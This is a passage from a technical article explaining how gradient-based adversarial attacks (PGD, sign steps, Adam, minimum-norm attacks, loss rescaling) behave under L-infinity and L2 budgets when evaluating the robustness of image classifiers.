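| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 500 | 50 |

An attack that starts at a random point may need to move a pixel's perturbation by up to 2ε, from −ε to ε. While training their MNIST models, Maini and colleagues used only 50 L-infinity steps of 0.01. Those steps add up to 0.5, which is less than the full distance of 0.6.

### Why a fixed step can oscillate

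Larger steps cover the distance faster but are worse at settling on a precise point. For example, the loss 3a − (b − 0.2)², again with an L-infinity budget of 1, has its maximum at (1, 0.2). With a step size of 0.5, an attack starting from zero moves to (0.5, 0.5) and then alternates between (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) forever. The sign of the gradient in b is always correct, but b can only move by 0.5. If the model made errors only when b was between 0.1 and 0.3, this attack would never find one.

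Doldo and colleagues found that this happens often on real models. They ran L-infinity PGD from a zero start with a step size of ε/4, for up to 1,000 steps per image, on twelve models trained to resist attack. Ignoring pixel limits, each entry of the perturbation can then take only nine values, from −ε to ε in increments of ε/4, so the number of possible perturbations is finite. The next step depends only on the current perturbation, so once the attack revisits a perturbation, it repeats the same cycle forever.

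A run confined to a finite set of points must eventually cycle, but with thousands of pixels this could take an extremely long time. In practice, cycles usually formed quickly. On eight of the twelve models, the median unsuccessful run lasted between 33 and 88 steps before repeating, but on two CIFAR-100 models it used all 1,000 steps without repeating. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robust accuracy as running to the end, and it cut total steps on the ImageNet models by between 42% and 92%. All the cycles Doldo and colleagues saw were on the boundary of the ball.

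Steps taken after a cycle has begun are useless, so a large step count alone does not show that an attack was thorough. The median successful run took two or three steps on every model, although Doldo and colleagues warn that some images need thousands.

An attacker can shrink the step size over time, let the attack adjust it automatically, or make it random. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) makes it random by multiplying each entry of the sign vector by its own random number between 0 and 2α at every iteration. The expected first-order gain is the same as for an ordinary sign step of size α, but some pixels move almost twice as far and others hardly move, so the attack is less likely to fall into a cycle.

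Chiang and colleagues tested random step sizes on the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had released, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. With 20 steps, random step sizes lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92%. With 100 steps, they lowered it only from 45.29% to 45.20%, so most of the advantage disappeared. On MNIST the advantage remained, at 0.84 percentage points with 100 steps and 0.91 with 500. Chiang and colleagues also found that tuning the fixed step size improved ordinary PGD on the CIFAR-10 model, so part of the 20-step gap may be due to a poor choice of α.

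### Random starts and restarts

A deterministic attack that starts at zero gives the same result every time, so restarting it can help only if the starting point changes. Under L-infinity, the attacker can draw each entry of δ uniformly from −ε to ε. Under L2, a uniform random point in the ball has a random direction and, when δ has thousands of entries, almost always lies very close to the surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that the point lies less than 99% of the way from the center to the surface is below one in a trillion.

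PGD finds different L-infinity maxima from different random starts. Mądry and colleagues found that these maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and that the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The losses at the maxima were still similar, as the first section described, which suggests that restarts matter mainly for images near the border between robust and vulnerable.

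Estimates of how much restarts help vary widely. Maini and colleagues report that up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10% across all their models. That figure covers a suite of attacks, and they say restarts especially helped the ones that use no gradients. For PGD alone, Chiang and colleagues found that ten restarts of 20 steps lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.21%. A single run of 100 steps reached 45.29% with half as many gradient computations.

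Doldo and colleagues tried restarting the attack from a new random point whenever it entered a cycle, with a limit of 500 steps per image. Compared with stopping at the cycle, this changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points on seven CIFAR models. Restarts therefore added little in these tests to an attack that had already run long enough, but they are still worth using when a few images could change the result of a close comparison.

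### Attacks that adjust the radius

The algorithm so far uses a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image. An evaluator can then use one set of results to compute the robust accuracy at any budget, as the fraction of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the attack found no adversarial perturbation within that budget. Two minimum-norm attacks take normalized gradient steps while changing the radius of the ball.

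In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues describe an L2 attack that starts at the original image with a radius of 1. At each iteration, it takes an L2-normalized step to raise the cross-entropy loss. It then shrinks the radius by 5% if the current image is adversarial, or enlarges it by 5% if not. Finally, it rescales the perturbation to exactly the new radius, even if this lengthens it, and clips the pixels. The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation from the run.

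Near the smallest perturbation, the gradient becomes parallel to the perturbation, as in the two-variable example. The step then no longer changes its direction, and the perturbation moves in and out across the class boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so it still shrinks slightly. The step size falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, which helps the direction settle.

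On ImageNet, the attack took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took over 35 hours and found larger perturbations. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the normalized step, because Carlini and Wagner's attack also uses a different loss and must search for the constant in its objective for each image.

Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extend the idea to other norms, including L-infinity. They take steps to lower the margin, meaning the margin loss with its sign reversed. Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius with the dual norm:

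radius = ‖δ‖ + margin / ‖g‖_*

The second term is the straight-line estimate of the remaining distance to an error. After the first success, the radius shrinks or grows by a small percentage, as in Rony and colleagues' attack, but the percentage falls over time to damp the oscillation. The projection also does not change a perturbation that is already inside the ball. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with no limit on the radius so that the attack can first explore freely.

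Pintor and colleagues call their update "normalized steepest descent", but they divide the gradient by its L2 length in every norm. The name doesn't fit under L-infinity, where the steepest step is the sign step. A step of L2 length 1 also changes each pixel value very little, by only 0.018 if spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Pintor and colleagues compensate with initial step sizes of 10 to 1,000 under L-infinity, compared with 1 to 10 in the other norms.

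Steps that large push most pixels far beyond the L-infinity radius, and the projection clips them back to it. Early in a run, the clipped perturbation is therefore close to the radius times the sign vector, much as if the attack had used the signs directly. This resemblance fades as the step size decays towards 0.00001, so the attack's L-infinity results are only indirect evidence about the sign step.

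## Why the length of the gradient is discarded

Dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length removes its overall size but keeps the proportions between pixels, while taking the sign of each component removes both. Removing the overall size usually helps, because that size depends heavily on how confident the model is. It is less clear whether removing the proportions weakens an L-infinity attack.

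The practical reason for normalizing, according to Maini and colleagues, is that gradients at the original image are typically too small for raw steps to make efficient progress. With the cross-entropy loss, their small size follows from the formula for the gradient.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

The cross-entropy loss is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). When the logit zᵢ increases, the second term grows at the rate

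exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = pᵢ

which is the probability that the model assigns to class i. The first term changes only if i is the true class, at a rate of −1. Therefore

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the true class, and pᵢ for every other class

The gradient with respect to the logits is thus the list of predicted probabilities, minus 1 in the true class's entry. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

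g = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over all classes i other than y

where ∇zᵢ is the gradient of class i's logit with respect to the pixels. Now let qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_y), which is class i's share of the probability that the model gives to wrong classes. These shares add up to 1, so the formula becomes

g = (1 − p_y) Σ qᵢ∇(zᵢ − z_y)

The sum is a weighted average of the directions that raise each wrong class's logit relative to the true class's. The factor in front, the total probability of the wrong classes, multiplies every pixel's entry equally, so it affects the gradient's length but not its direction. The weights depend only on how the wrong classes' logits compare with one another, so raising the true class's logit by a constant shrinks the gradient without changing its direction.

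If the true class's logit in a ten-class model leads every other logit by 20, each other class has a probability of e⁻²⁰ / (1 + 9e⁻²⁰), or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, and all nine together have about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. For illustration, we assume that the weighted average in the formula has an L2 length of 10. The table compares the steps at three leads, using a step size of 0.05.

| Lead of the true logit | Probability of all wrong classes | Gradient length | Raw step length | L2-normalized step length |
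|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.57 | 0.029 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.00041 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 |

Ten normalized steps in a straight line reach the boundary of the L2 ball of radius 0.5. At a lead of 20, unnormalized steps would take about 54 million iterations to reach it if the gradient stayed the same size.

A larger step size doesn't solve the problem. At a lead of 20, the step size would have to be about 270,000 for the first raw step to have a length of 0.05. At a lead of 5, the same step size would produce a step of length 154,000, while the ball has a radius of only 0.5. A test set can easily contain images with both leads, and a single attack may go from the larger lead to the smaller as it lowers the model's confidence.

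### When rounding changes the direction

Normalizing restores the length of a tiny gradient, but it can't correct a direction that was computed wrongly. Neural networks often run in single precision, a 32-bit format that stores about seven significant digits. Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At a lead of 20, the true class's probability is about 1 − 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to exactly 1 in this format.

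The true class's entry in the logit gradient, p_y − 1, then becomes 0 when it should be −1.9 × 10⁻⁸. The rivals' entries stay nonzero because single-precision numbers are spaced much more finely near 0 than near 1. The attack's gradient therefore keeps the terms that raise the rivals' scores but loses the term that lowers the true class's score.

Suppose an image has two pixels, ∇z_y is (−6, 0), and ∇zᵢ is (0, 2) for every rival class. The correct gradient is proportional to (6, 2), so the best L2 move mostly changes the first pixel, which lowers the true class's score. After rounding, the gradient is proportional to (0, 2), so the attack doesn't change the first pixel. The normalized step is still full size, but it achieves only 32% of the best first-order gain under L2 and 25% under L-infinity.

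At still larger leads, the other classes' probabilities also become too small to store. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the threshold at a lead of about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. Once every other class's probability is zero and the true class's is 1, the gradient is exactly zero, so normalizing it cannot recover a direction.

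An L2 attack can stall earlier because of the stability constant in its denominator. In the ten-class example, a lead of 30 gives a gradient length of about 8.4 × 10⁻¹². With a stability constant of 10⁻⁸, a common choice in Adam too, the L2 step shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.00004. The sign step keeps its full size because it has no denominator.

This failure also occurs in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 defence by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of L-infinity PGD on 1,000 test images, after dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which class scores highest, or the model's true robust accuracy. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective.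 Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

### How much to rescale

The attacker needs to choose how much to rescale. Yu and colleagues analyse what happens when an attack multiplies the logits by a number c. While the attack has not yet succeeded, the part of the gradient that helps the nearest rival catch up is proportional to

c(1 − p_y)

where p_y is now the true class's probability after rescaling. Increasing c makes the first factor larger but the second smaller. Yu and colleagues assume that the rounding error is at most a fixed amount, 2⁻²³ in single precision, so the bound on the relative error is lowest where c(1 − p_y) is highest.

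In the ten-class example, the best c is about 0.105, which reduces the lead from 20 to 2.1. The product c(1 − p_y) rises about three million times, from 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.055. An earlier loss by two of the same researchers, MIFPE, rescales the logits so that the gap between the top two is always 1. In this example, its product is 0.038, or 70% of the maximum. The 2025 paper's new loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best scale before every step.

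The fixed error bound is crude. It suits the true class's entry, where subtracting 1 from a number close to 1 leaves an error of roughly constant size. But it greatly overstates the error in the other classes' small probabilities, which single precision can store to about seven significant digits. The formula is therefore a sensible guide to the scale, though the exact optimum may differ.

Yu and colleagues tested the losses on 30 models, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a decreasing step size. They compared the results with published figures from AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that uses at least 4,900 iterations. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 models.

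| Model and norm | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues, L-infinity | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training, L-infinity | 83.34% | 45.75% | 45.81% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Rony and colleagues, L2 | 89.05% | 66.56% | 67.00% | 66.49% | 66.44% |

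The first model is the one that Croce and Hein examined. The cross-entropy attack lowered that model's accuracy by only about two percentage points, even with sign steps, while T-MIFPE more than halved it. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity tests, T-MIFPE left robust accuracy 0.6 to 3.2 points lower than cross-entropy did. The differences were smaller on the five L2 models, at 0.06 to 1.14 points. T-MIFPE beat the simpler MIFPE by at most 0.19 points on any model and did slightly worse on both ImageNet models.

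Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller floating-point errors. This explanation is convincing for the first model, but on the others, rescaling would change the attack's direction even with perfect arithmetic. A rival class whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight in the gradient, but only 1.1 times as much once the logits are divided by ten. Running the ordinary cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic would help separate the two effects, but they do not report this test.

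Logits can also be too small. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined 19 CIFAR-10 models and found one with logits large enough to cause precision problems and another with logits all close to zero. The second model gives every class a similar probability, so the gradient does not vanish, but it pushes the input almost equally toward every other class, even though one of them may be much easier to reach. On the four models with unusual logits or gradients, including these two, cross-entropy PGD overstated robustness by more than 7% compared with stronger attacks.

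Multiplying the logits by a number above 1 concentrates the weight on the leading rival, while a number below 1 spreads it out. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) uses this kind of scaling to get past a defence that weights training examples by how close they are to a class boundary.

### Changing the loss

The margin loss avoids the problem by leaving out the exponentials. Its gradient is ∇(zᵢ − z_y), where i is the highest-scoring class other than y. This has no factor of 1 − p_y, so it doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. On Atzmon and colleagues' model, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss worked as well as T-MIFPE.

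The margin loss does grow and shrink with the logits themselves, so extreme rescaling could still make its gradient vanish. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

−(z_y − max zᵢ) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where the maximum is again over classes other than y. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same.

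Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Using the version of standard PGD that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy, they found averages of 54.84% for cross-entropy, 50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR. The margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5% better, so they consider DLR more stable. But in Yu and colleagues' tests on Atzmon and colleagues' model, DLR gave a robust accuracy of 45.10%, five points worse than the margin loss. Under L2, Croce and Hein found only small differences between the losses.

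### Whether the sign step loses useful information

The reasons for ignoring the gradient's overall length apply to both norms, but the L-infinity sign step also discards the relative sizes of the pixels' gradients. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows this by writing the sign step as a rescaled gradient. In effect, each pixel has its own step size, α / |gᵢ|, so the pixels with the smallest gradients get the largest multipliers.

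Discarding the proportions between the gradient's components loses nothing to first order, because the sign step is the best move of its size under L-infinity. Chiang and colleagues write that the sign step's advantage over raw gradients "has puzzled the robustness community" and suggest that its strong fluctuations may help an attack escape poor solutions. The first-order derivation is a simpler explanation, but it covers only one short step, and keeping the proportions might still help over a whole run.

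Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested this by comparing three updates. In each one, clip limits every entry of the perturbation to between −ε and ε:

- Sign steps: new δ = clip(δ + α sign(g))
- Raw steps: new δ = clip(δ + αg)
- Raw gradient descent (RGD): new h = h + αg, and new δ = clip(h)

RGD adds up the raw steps in a hidden variable h. It never clips h, so h can go far outside the ball. It computes each gradient at the clipped perturbation.

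Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set with an L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy after different numbers of steps, and the share of pixel values changed by exactly ε or −ε after the last step.

| Update | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | At the boundary after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.84% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
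| Raw steps | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.98% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 43.40% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

After seven steps, sign steps beat raw steps by 1.35 percentage points, but RGD beat sign steps by 0.31 points, or 31 images on the full test set of 10,000.

The study tuned each update's step size separately by grid search. For sign steps, the search covered seven values from 0.2ε to 2ε. For the other two updates, it ran from 1 to at least 30,000 because the raw gradients were very small. Sign steps started from a random point and the other two updates from zero, since those choices gave the lowest robust accuracy. Switching the starting points changed each update's seven-step figure by at most 0.16 points.

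They matter more to the early figures. After one step, the sign attack's perturbation still contains much of its random starting noise. RGD and raw steps make the same first move if they start from zero with the same step size, so the three-point difference between them after one step must come from their different step sizes.

Yang and colleagues blame clipping for the poor results of raw steps. Suppose ε is 0.03 and a pixel's first two raw steps are +0.10 and −0.02. If the attack clips after each step, the pixel's perturbation goes to 0.03 and then to 0.01, even though the first gradient was five times as strong as the second. Under RGD, the unclipped h goes to 0.10 and then to 0.08, so the clipped perturbation stays at 0.03. However, if the early gradient was misleading, h has to fall from 0.10 to below 0.03 before the pixel can leave the boundary.

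The paper attributes the advantage of sign steps over raw steps to how far they move the pixels. For a small network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, it proves an upper bound on a step's gain that grows with the size of the changes the step makes. But an upper bound doesn't show that larger changes actually gain more. RGD also put fewer pixels at the boundary than sign steps did, yet gave lower robust accuracy, so reaching the boundary can't be all that matters.

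Unlike the sign attack, RGD keeps the gradient's magnitudes and does not clip between steps. Yang and colleagues did not test an attack that accumulates sign steps without clipping, so we can't tell from their study how much each change contributes. They also did not test a step that removes the gradient's overall length but keeps the proportions between its entries. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* describes such a step, which under L-infinity divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry.

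RGD's small advantage was consistent across other robust models. It gave lower robust accuracy than sign steps in 17 of 19 seven-step comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and tied in the other two. The median difference was 0.33 points and the largest was 1.15. Raw steps with clipping were worse than sign steps in 15 of the 19 comparisons, by up to 4.9 points.

Yang and colleagues also tried 5, 10 and 20 steps at a larger budget of 16/255, and found that the gap between RGD and sign steps shrank with more steps. They recommend RGD mainly for attacks with few steps. In another test, they used RGD for the first two steps of a 100-step attack, Croce and Hein's version of PGD with an automatic step size. This lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.33 points on 11 models.

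On classifiers without adversarial training, sign steps did slightly better than RGD when the attack used the classifier's own gradients. Yang and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers to create adversarial images to use against other models. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, sign steps fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 98.76% of images, RGD on 98.22% and raw steps on 78.99%. Sign steps also came first in the other three combinations of dataset and budget, each time by less than one point over RGD. Shrinking gradients could explain the lead over RGD, because ordinary models are usually more confident than adversarially trained ones and RGD doesn't adjust its step size to the gradient.

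The order reversed when Yang and colleagues tested the finished images on other models. RGD's images fooled every one more often than the sign attack's did, whether or not the model had adversarial training. On an ordinary DenseNet-121, with the same CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, RGD succeeded 79.66% of the time and sign steps 65.74%. These figures measure how well adversarial images transfer between models, not how many an attack finds on a model whose gradients it can compute.

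Independent replications of RGD's advantage are hard to find. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks in computer vision, repeats the claim that RGD consistently outperforms PGD but does not retest it.

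## How Adam-based attacks behave in each norm

Adam's step, like that of normalized steepest descent, does not depend on the gradient's overall length. Adam divides each pixel's gradient by a running estimate of its typical magnitude, which also removes most of the differences in size between pixels' gradients, much as the sign step does. It uses the same formula for every norm. This scaling suits the L-infinity ball, but under L2 it can keep an attack from reaching the best perturbation.

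### Adam's update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, presented the method as a way to train models on noisy data, where it minimizes a loss. An attack uses the same formulas but adds the step instead of subtracting it. At step t, Adam takes the gradient g and computes the following for every entry separately:

- Running average of the gradient: new m = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- Running average of its square: new v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
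- Bias correction: m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
- Step: new δ = δ + αm̂ / (√v̂ + κ)

Both averages start at zero. Kingma and Ba recommend β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a stability constant κ of 10⁻⁸. (They call the constant ε, which here means the budget.)

Adam discounts old gradients much faster in m than in v. A gradient from ten steps ago has 35% of the weight of the newest one in m, while its square has 99% in v. Even after 100 steps, the first squared gradient has 91% of the weight of the last. During an attack of ordinary length, m̂ therefore reflects roughly the last ten or twenty gradients, while √v̂ is close to the root mean square of all the gradients so far.

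The bias correction matters most at the start. After one step, m is only 0.1g and v is only 0.001g², because both averages start at zero. Dividing by 1 − 0.9 and 1 − 0.999 restores g and g². Without the correction, the first step would be about 3.2 times as long (0.1 / √0.001).

Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 1,000, so the step hardly changes. Like normalized steps, Adam therefore works with the small gradients of a confident model, until the gradients get close to κ. Kingma and Ba point out that this also holds for each entry separately. If one pixel's gradients were always ten times larger and the rest stayed the same, Adam's steps would not change.

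### The projected attack

Gowal and colleagues describe PGD as a loop with a replaceable optimizer, which turns each gradient into a step. The optimizer can be Adam or normalized steepest descent, which takes the gradient's sign or divides the gradient by its L2 length. The starting points, projections and restarts can stay the same for both. Each restart resets Adam's averages, so gradients from one run do not affect the next.

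On the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so each entry of the perturbation changes by

αg / (|g| + κ)

For a gradient entry of 1 and a κ of 10⁻⁸, the size of the first Adam step differs from α by one part in a hundred million, so the step is almost exactly a sign step. This is true even in an L2 attack, because the formula includes neither the budget nor the norm.

The norm does affect how large that step is relative to the ball. A sign step of size α has an L2 length of α√d, where d is the number of entries in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so an Adam step size of 0.01 gives a first step of length 0.55, which is longer than the common L2 budget of 0.5. To match an L2-normalized step of 0.05, Adam needs a step size of about 0.0009. If a comparison gives both attacks the same α under L2, their steps have very different lengths.

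When Gowal and colleagues tune an L-infinity attack, they usually start with Adam, the margin loss and a deliberately large step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the ball is only 0.063 wide, so the first step takes nearly every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, wherever the random start placed it. Most of the finer adjustments come after the step size drops to 0.01 and then 0.001.

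Later steps can differ from sign steps because m̂ and √v̂ no longer have the same magnitude. But √v̂ + κ is always positive, so the step always has the same sign as m̂. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* that if an L-infinity attack took the sign of Adam's step, the second average would have no effect on the direction, and the attack would reduce to an earlier method that takes the sign of accumulated gradients.

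Yin and colleagues therefore leave out the sign. They divide each gradient by its L1 norm, compute Adam's direction from the result, rescale it to a chosen L2 length, add it to the image and clip. The step lengths add up to ε√d, the distance from the centre of the L-infinity ball to a corner. With their settings of ten steps, β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.999, the first step is about 20% of this total and the last about 6%.

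The step size shrinks because of the attack's rescaling, although this is described as a feature of Adam. In the original algorithm, the factors that the attack uses to shorten its steps only correct the moving averages for starting at zero. If the gradient never changes, every ordinary Adam step has the same size.

### A constant gradient under L-infinity

The methods are simplest to compare on the linear loss g · δ, whose gradient is g everywhere. After t steps, m is (1 − β₁ᵗ)g, which bias correction rescales to g. Likewise, v̂ is g². Apart from the tiny effect of κ, every Adam step is therefore the same as the first, adding α to each entry of δ with a positive gradient and subtracting α from each entry with a negative one.

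Under L-infinity, an Adam-based attack behaves the same as normalized steepest descent. Both attacks push each entry of the perturbation until clipping stops it at ε or −ε, whichever has the sign of its gradient. The result, ε sign(g), is the maximum over the ball. If a pixel reaches 0 or 1 first, both attacks leave it there, which is again the best allowed value.

This agreement doesn't depend on the particular numbers that Adam divides by. Suppose an attack multiplies each gradient entry gᵢ by some positive number dᵢ before it steps and clips. An entry then stays where it is only if

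- its gradient is zero,
- its gradient is positive and it is already at its upper limit, or
- its gradient is negative and it is already at its lower limit.

These conditions depend on the sign of gᵢ, which a positive multiplier cannot change. They are exactly the conditions for a stationary point, where no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. Rescaling the entries therefore does not change the stationary points of a clipped attack, even when the loss is nonlinear.

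Adam can still change which stationary point the attack reaches, and how quickly. Because m̂ averages past gradients, it may still have the opposite sign to the current gradient and move an entry of the perturbation away from a stationary point. If the perturbation stays in one place, though, m̂ approaches the gradient there.

### A constant gradient under L2

Under L2, the two methods finish in different places. The best perturbation is εg / ‖g‖₂, and the L2-normalized step heads straight for it. Adam adds α sign(g) at every step, and ordinary rescaling changes the length of the perturbation but not its direction. Starting from zero, an Adam attack therefore settles at

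ε sign(g) / √d

A random start almost always leads to the same point, because every step adds the same vector while the rescaling shrinks the earlier perturbation.

Since g · sign(g) = ‖g‖₁, the gain there is ε‖g‖₁ / √d. The best possible gain is ε‖g‖₂, so Adam's share of it is

‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂)

This gain ratio is also the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is never above 1, and it equals 1 only if every entry has the same absolute value. (The formula assumes that no entry is zero. Entries with zero gradient do not move, so d should count only the others.)

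For the gradient (10, 1, 1, 1) from the second section, the ratio is 13 / (2 × 10.15), or 0.64. With a budget of 1, Adam settles at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the gain is 6.5. This point isn't a local maximum, since the nearby perturbation (0.6, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46) has almost the same length and gains about 7.4. The Adam attack never moves towards it, because each step raises all four entries equally and the rescaling then shrinks them equally.

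The second section's figure of about 80% for normally distributed entries is the same ratio, because the average absolute value of such an entry is √(2/π) times its root mean square. Much lower ratios require a very uneven gradient. The table shows the ratio for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, when one gradient entry is larger than the rest and the rest are equal.

| Size of the other 3,071 entries, relative to the largest | Share of the best gain |
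|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.99 |
| 1/100 | 0.50 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.07 |
| 1/100,000 | 0.02 |

When one gradient entry is a hundred times as large as every other, Adam still gets half of the best possible gain because the many small entries add up. The ratio of Adam's gain to the best gain approaches its minimum of 1/√3,072, or 0.018, only when the largest entry is much larger than the sum of all the others.

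On a linear loss, multiplying an Adam attack's budget by the ratio gives the budget at which normalized steepest descent achieves the same gain. At a ratio of 0.8, an Adam attack with a budget of 0.5 gains only as much as normalized steepest descent does with a budget of 0.4.

No step size makes Adam optimal under L2, because its steps do not depend on the relative sizes of different pixels' gradients. For example, the gradients (10, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) produce the same steps. This does no harm under L-infinity, where both gradients have the same best perturbation, but under L2 the best perturbations differ, so Adam must miss at least one of them.

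*ZO-AdaMM* (2019), which adapts Adam to problems where the optimizer must estimate gradients from loss values, proves a similar result for another constraint. In its two-variable example, Adam with Euclidean projection starts at (0.5, 0.5) and stays there, although the point is not stationary. The paper adds that many designers of adversarial training algorithms ignore this issue.

A sign step followed by projection can make no progress even when the loss could still increase. For example, an attacker may want to maximize a loss of 2a + b while keeping a + b at most 1. From (0.5, 0.5), a sign step raises both variables by the same amount, and projecting to the nearest allowed point returns them to (0.5, 0.5). Raising a and lowering b by the same amount would increase the loss while keeping their sum at 1.

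### What changes when the gradient varies

The gain ratio is exact only for constant gradients, and a neural network's gradient changes as the perturbation moves. However, the constant-gradient case still limits where an L2 Adam attack can converge. If the perturbation stops moving while the step size stays fixed, the gradient also stops changing, so Adam's averages approach g and g² and its step approaches α sign(g). Rescaling cancels this step only if the perturbation already points along sign(g).

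At such a point, every entry of the perturbation has the same absolute value, ε/√d, except for pixels at a limit or with a gradient close to or below κ. This value is about 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 0.5. At a true L2 maximum on the boundary, the perturbation is instead proportional to the gradient, so the attack cannot converge there unless the gradient entries all have about the same magnitude.

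In the two-variable example from the third section, the loss is 3a + b + 2ab with an L2 budget of 1. Normalized steepest descent reaches the maximum of 3.97 near (0.84, 0.55). Adam with ordinary rescaling settles at (0.71, 0.71) once its moving averages have adjusted, and the loss there is 3.83, or 96% of the maximum. The shortfall is small partly because the gradient becomes more even as the attack proceeds. The gradient starts at (3, 1), with a gain ratio of 0.89, and is (4.4, 2.4) where Adam settles, with a ratio of 0.96.

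In practice, an attack often ends long before it converges, because it succeeds, runs out of steps, or its step size becomes too small for it to move far. Before convergence, its direction can differ noticeably from the sign vector. When a pixel's gradient keeps switching sign, positive and negative values cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, so the pixel moves much less than α. This may help under L2 because it leaves more of the budget for pixels with steady gradients. If those pixels also have the largest gradients, Adam does better than the gain ratio predicts.

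A lower gain also doesn't necessarily mean fewer successes. If two thirds of the best gain is enough to change the model's answer on most vulnerable images, Adam would do worse only on the rest. An evaluator can compute the ratio of Adam's gain to the best gain from a single gradient, but has to run both attacks to find out how many images the difference affects.

### Small gradients and old gradients

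Even under L-infinity, Adam's later steps are not always sign steps, and one reason is the stability constant. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 10⁻¹⁰ and κ is 10⁻⁸. On the first step, the pixel moves by

α × 10⁻¹⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.01α

or about 1% of the intended distance, while a sign step moves it by the full α. A pixel whose gradient equals κ moves by half of α.

The same constant shrinks an L2-normalized step less than an Adam step, because the attack adds it to the length of the whole gradient. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient were 10⁻¹⁰, the gradient's length would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the L2-normalized step would keep about 36% of its intended length, compared with 1% for Adam.

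Gradients this small can occur on confident models. In the previous section's example, the cross-entropy gradient had length 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ when the true class led by 20 logits. If that length is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each entry is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, and Adam's first step moves each pixel by a quarter of α, while the L2-normalized step keeps 95% of its length.

Gowal and colleagues found that the sign function was sometimes more efficient than Adam, for example on models with saturating activations such as the sigmoid. Saturated units have very small gradients, so Adam's stability constant may be part of the reason, though Gowal and colleagues do not test this.

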